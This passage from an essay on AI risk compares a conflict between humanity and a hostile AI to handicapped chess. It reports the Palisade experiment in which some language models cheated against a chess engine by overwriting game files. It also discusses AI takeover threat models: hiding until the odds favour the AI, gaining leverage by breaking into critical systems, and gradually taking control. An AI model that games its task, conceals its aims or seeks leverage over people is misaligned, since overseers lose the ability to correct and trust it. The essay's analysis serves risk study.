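In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak relies more directly on friendly AI than he and Edelman had earlier. He writes that North Korea could perhaps have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger. He concludes that the danger from a hostile superintelligence depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He expects humanity to survive as long as people devote more computing power to defence than attackers have, although the ratio needed might change. But he accepts that people would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy them. His optimistic case therefore requires that developers have already aligned most of the powerful AIs.

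Humanity may also fail to act as one player. A large army can lose to a smaller one if it arrives in separate groups, and governments and companies might respond to an AI one at a time. Some might side with it for profit. One of titotal's readers pointed out that even if researchers worked out how much power an AI can safely have, everyone would still need to respect the limit despite the competitive advantage of exceeding it.

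The grandmasters who played against handicapped engines each controlled all the pieces on their side. If a different person had controlled each piece, and some of those people had wanted the engine to win, an extra queen would have been worth much less. Games therefore probably overstate how well humanity would use an advantage in resources.

### Moves outside the rules

A chess engine can choose only from the legal moves, but an AI may be able to change the game itself. Fortune (2025) reported an experiment by the research organisation Palisade in which language models played against a strong chess engine and could type commands into the computer running the game. Some models overwrote the game's files or used another copy of the engine to choose their moves. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 tried this without being prompted, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when prompted.

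The researchers told the models to win, so it isn't clear whether the models understood that this was cheating. But the experiment shows that access can matter more than skill at the game. The models could cheat only because the researchers let them enter commands, and getting better at chess would not have given them that ability. Similarly, a company that gives an AI access to its servers may be giving it options that nobody has thought of.

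People can also invent new moves, such as designing better monitoring or using an AI to find and repair weaknesses in their software before an attacker does. A larger choice of strategies may well favour the more intelligent side, but the side with more laboratories and factories has more ways to put its ideas into practice.

The physical world also slows everyone down. An AI might invent a weapon in an hour, but building it could still take months of experiments and deliveries. Until it has machines that can repair its computers and supply them with power, it needs people to do that work, whether they are willing or deceived. These physical limits are the main difference that favours humanity, although they matter less for attacks that use only computers, such as hacking a bank or a power company.

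An AI would also have trouble practising. Barak and Edelman point out that AlphaZero could return to any position and try another move, which isn't possible in the real world. No AI could train on hundreds of thousands of real attempts to defeat humanity, as Leela's odds networks did with handicap games.

The first such AI might therefore resemble Stockfish playing without its queen, a very strong player that hasn't trained for its handicap. This lack of training would help humanity, because training for the handicap made a large difference in chess. But an AI could practise many of the separate skills, such as hacking and persuasion, in simulations or in its ordinary work. It is unknown how much a lack of full rehearsals would hold it back.

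### A loss that people cannot reverse

An amateur who loses to Stockfish can learn from the loss and play again, but humanity could not try again if an AI killed everyone or took permanent control.

Humanity would need a better chance of winning than a game player does, because it could not recover from a loss. A 90% score at queen odds is an excellent result for an amateur, but a 10% risk of losing everything would be terrible for humanity. A small advantage is enough for a backgammon player who can play many games, while humanity would need one large enough to make winning a single contest almost certain.

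People may also need to win more than once, because developers may build another dangerous AI after each one that people stop, and a single failure would be final. If people stop each dangerous AI with a probability of 99%, they have only a 13% chance of stopping 200 in a row. The calculation is the same as for an AI that tries to hide 200 suspicious acts, except that repetition now lowers people's chances instead of the AI's.

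The attempts would not be independent, however, because people could learn from a failed attack and strengthen their defences. KataGo's developers repaired its known weaknesses in this way, but researchers kept finding new attacks, which led to nothing worse than lost games. If the first successful attack on humanity were final, people would have no chance to learn from it.

### Whether there is a contest at all

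Changes in access, computing power, thinking time or the number of reliable allies make the handicap larger or smaller. They are the closest real-world equivalents of adding or removing a chess piece, though nobody can say how many pieces they are worth. Human coordination also changes the handicap, because it affects how much of humanity's advantage people can use.

Concealment affects whether a contest takes place and when. If an AI can hide and choose its moment, it will tend to fight only when its handicap is small enough to overcome. The resources people have today may then be a poor guide to their advantage in an actual conflict. Early discovery allows people to act while their advantage is still large.

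An AI that expects to lose might bargain instead of fighting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that a misaligned superintelligence could break into critical systems or steal sensitive information to gain leverage. People might also threaten to retaliate. Edelman thought this could deter the AI as long as it wasn't much more capable than its human-run rivals.

People might also hand over control gradually, without a fight. In a world of organisations like the one Christiano imagined, AIs could acquire most of the wealth and influence by outcompeting human companies. At each stage people might have enough resources to stop the AIs but prefer the profits. By the time they wanted control back, they might no longer have enough resources to take it.
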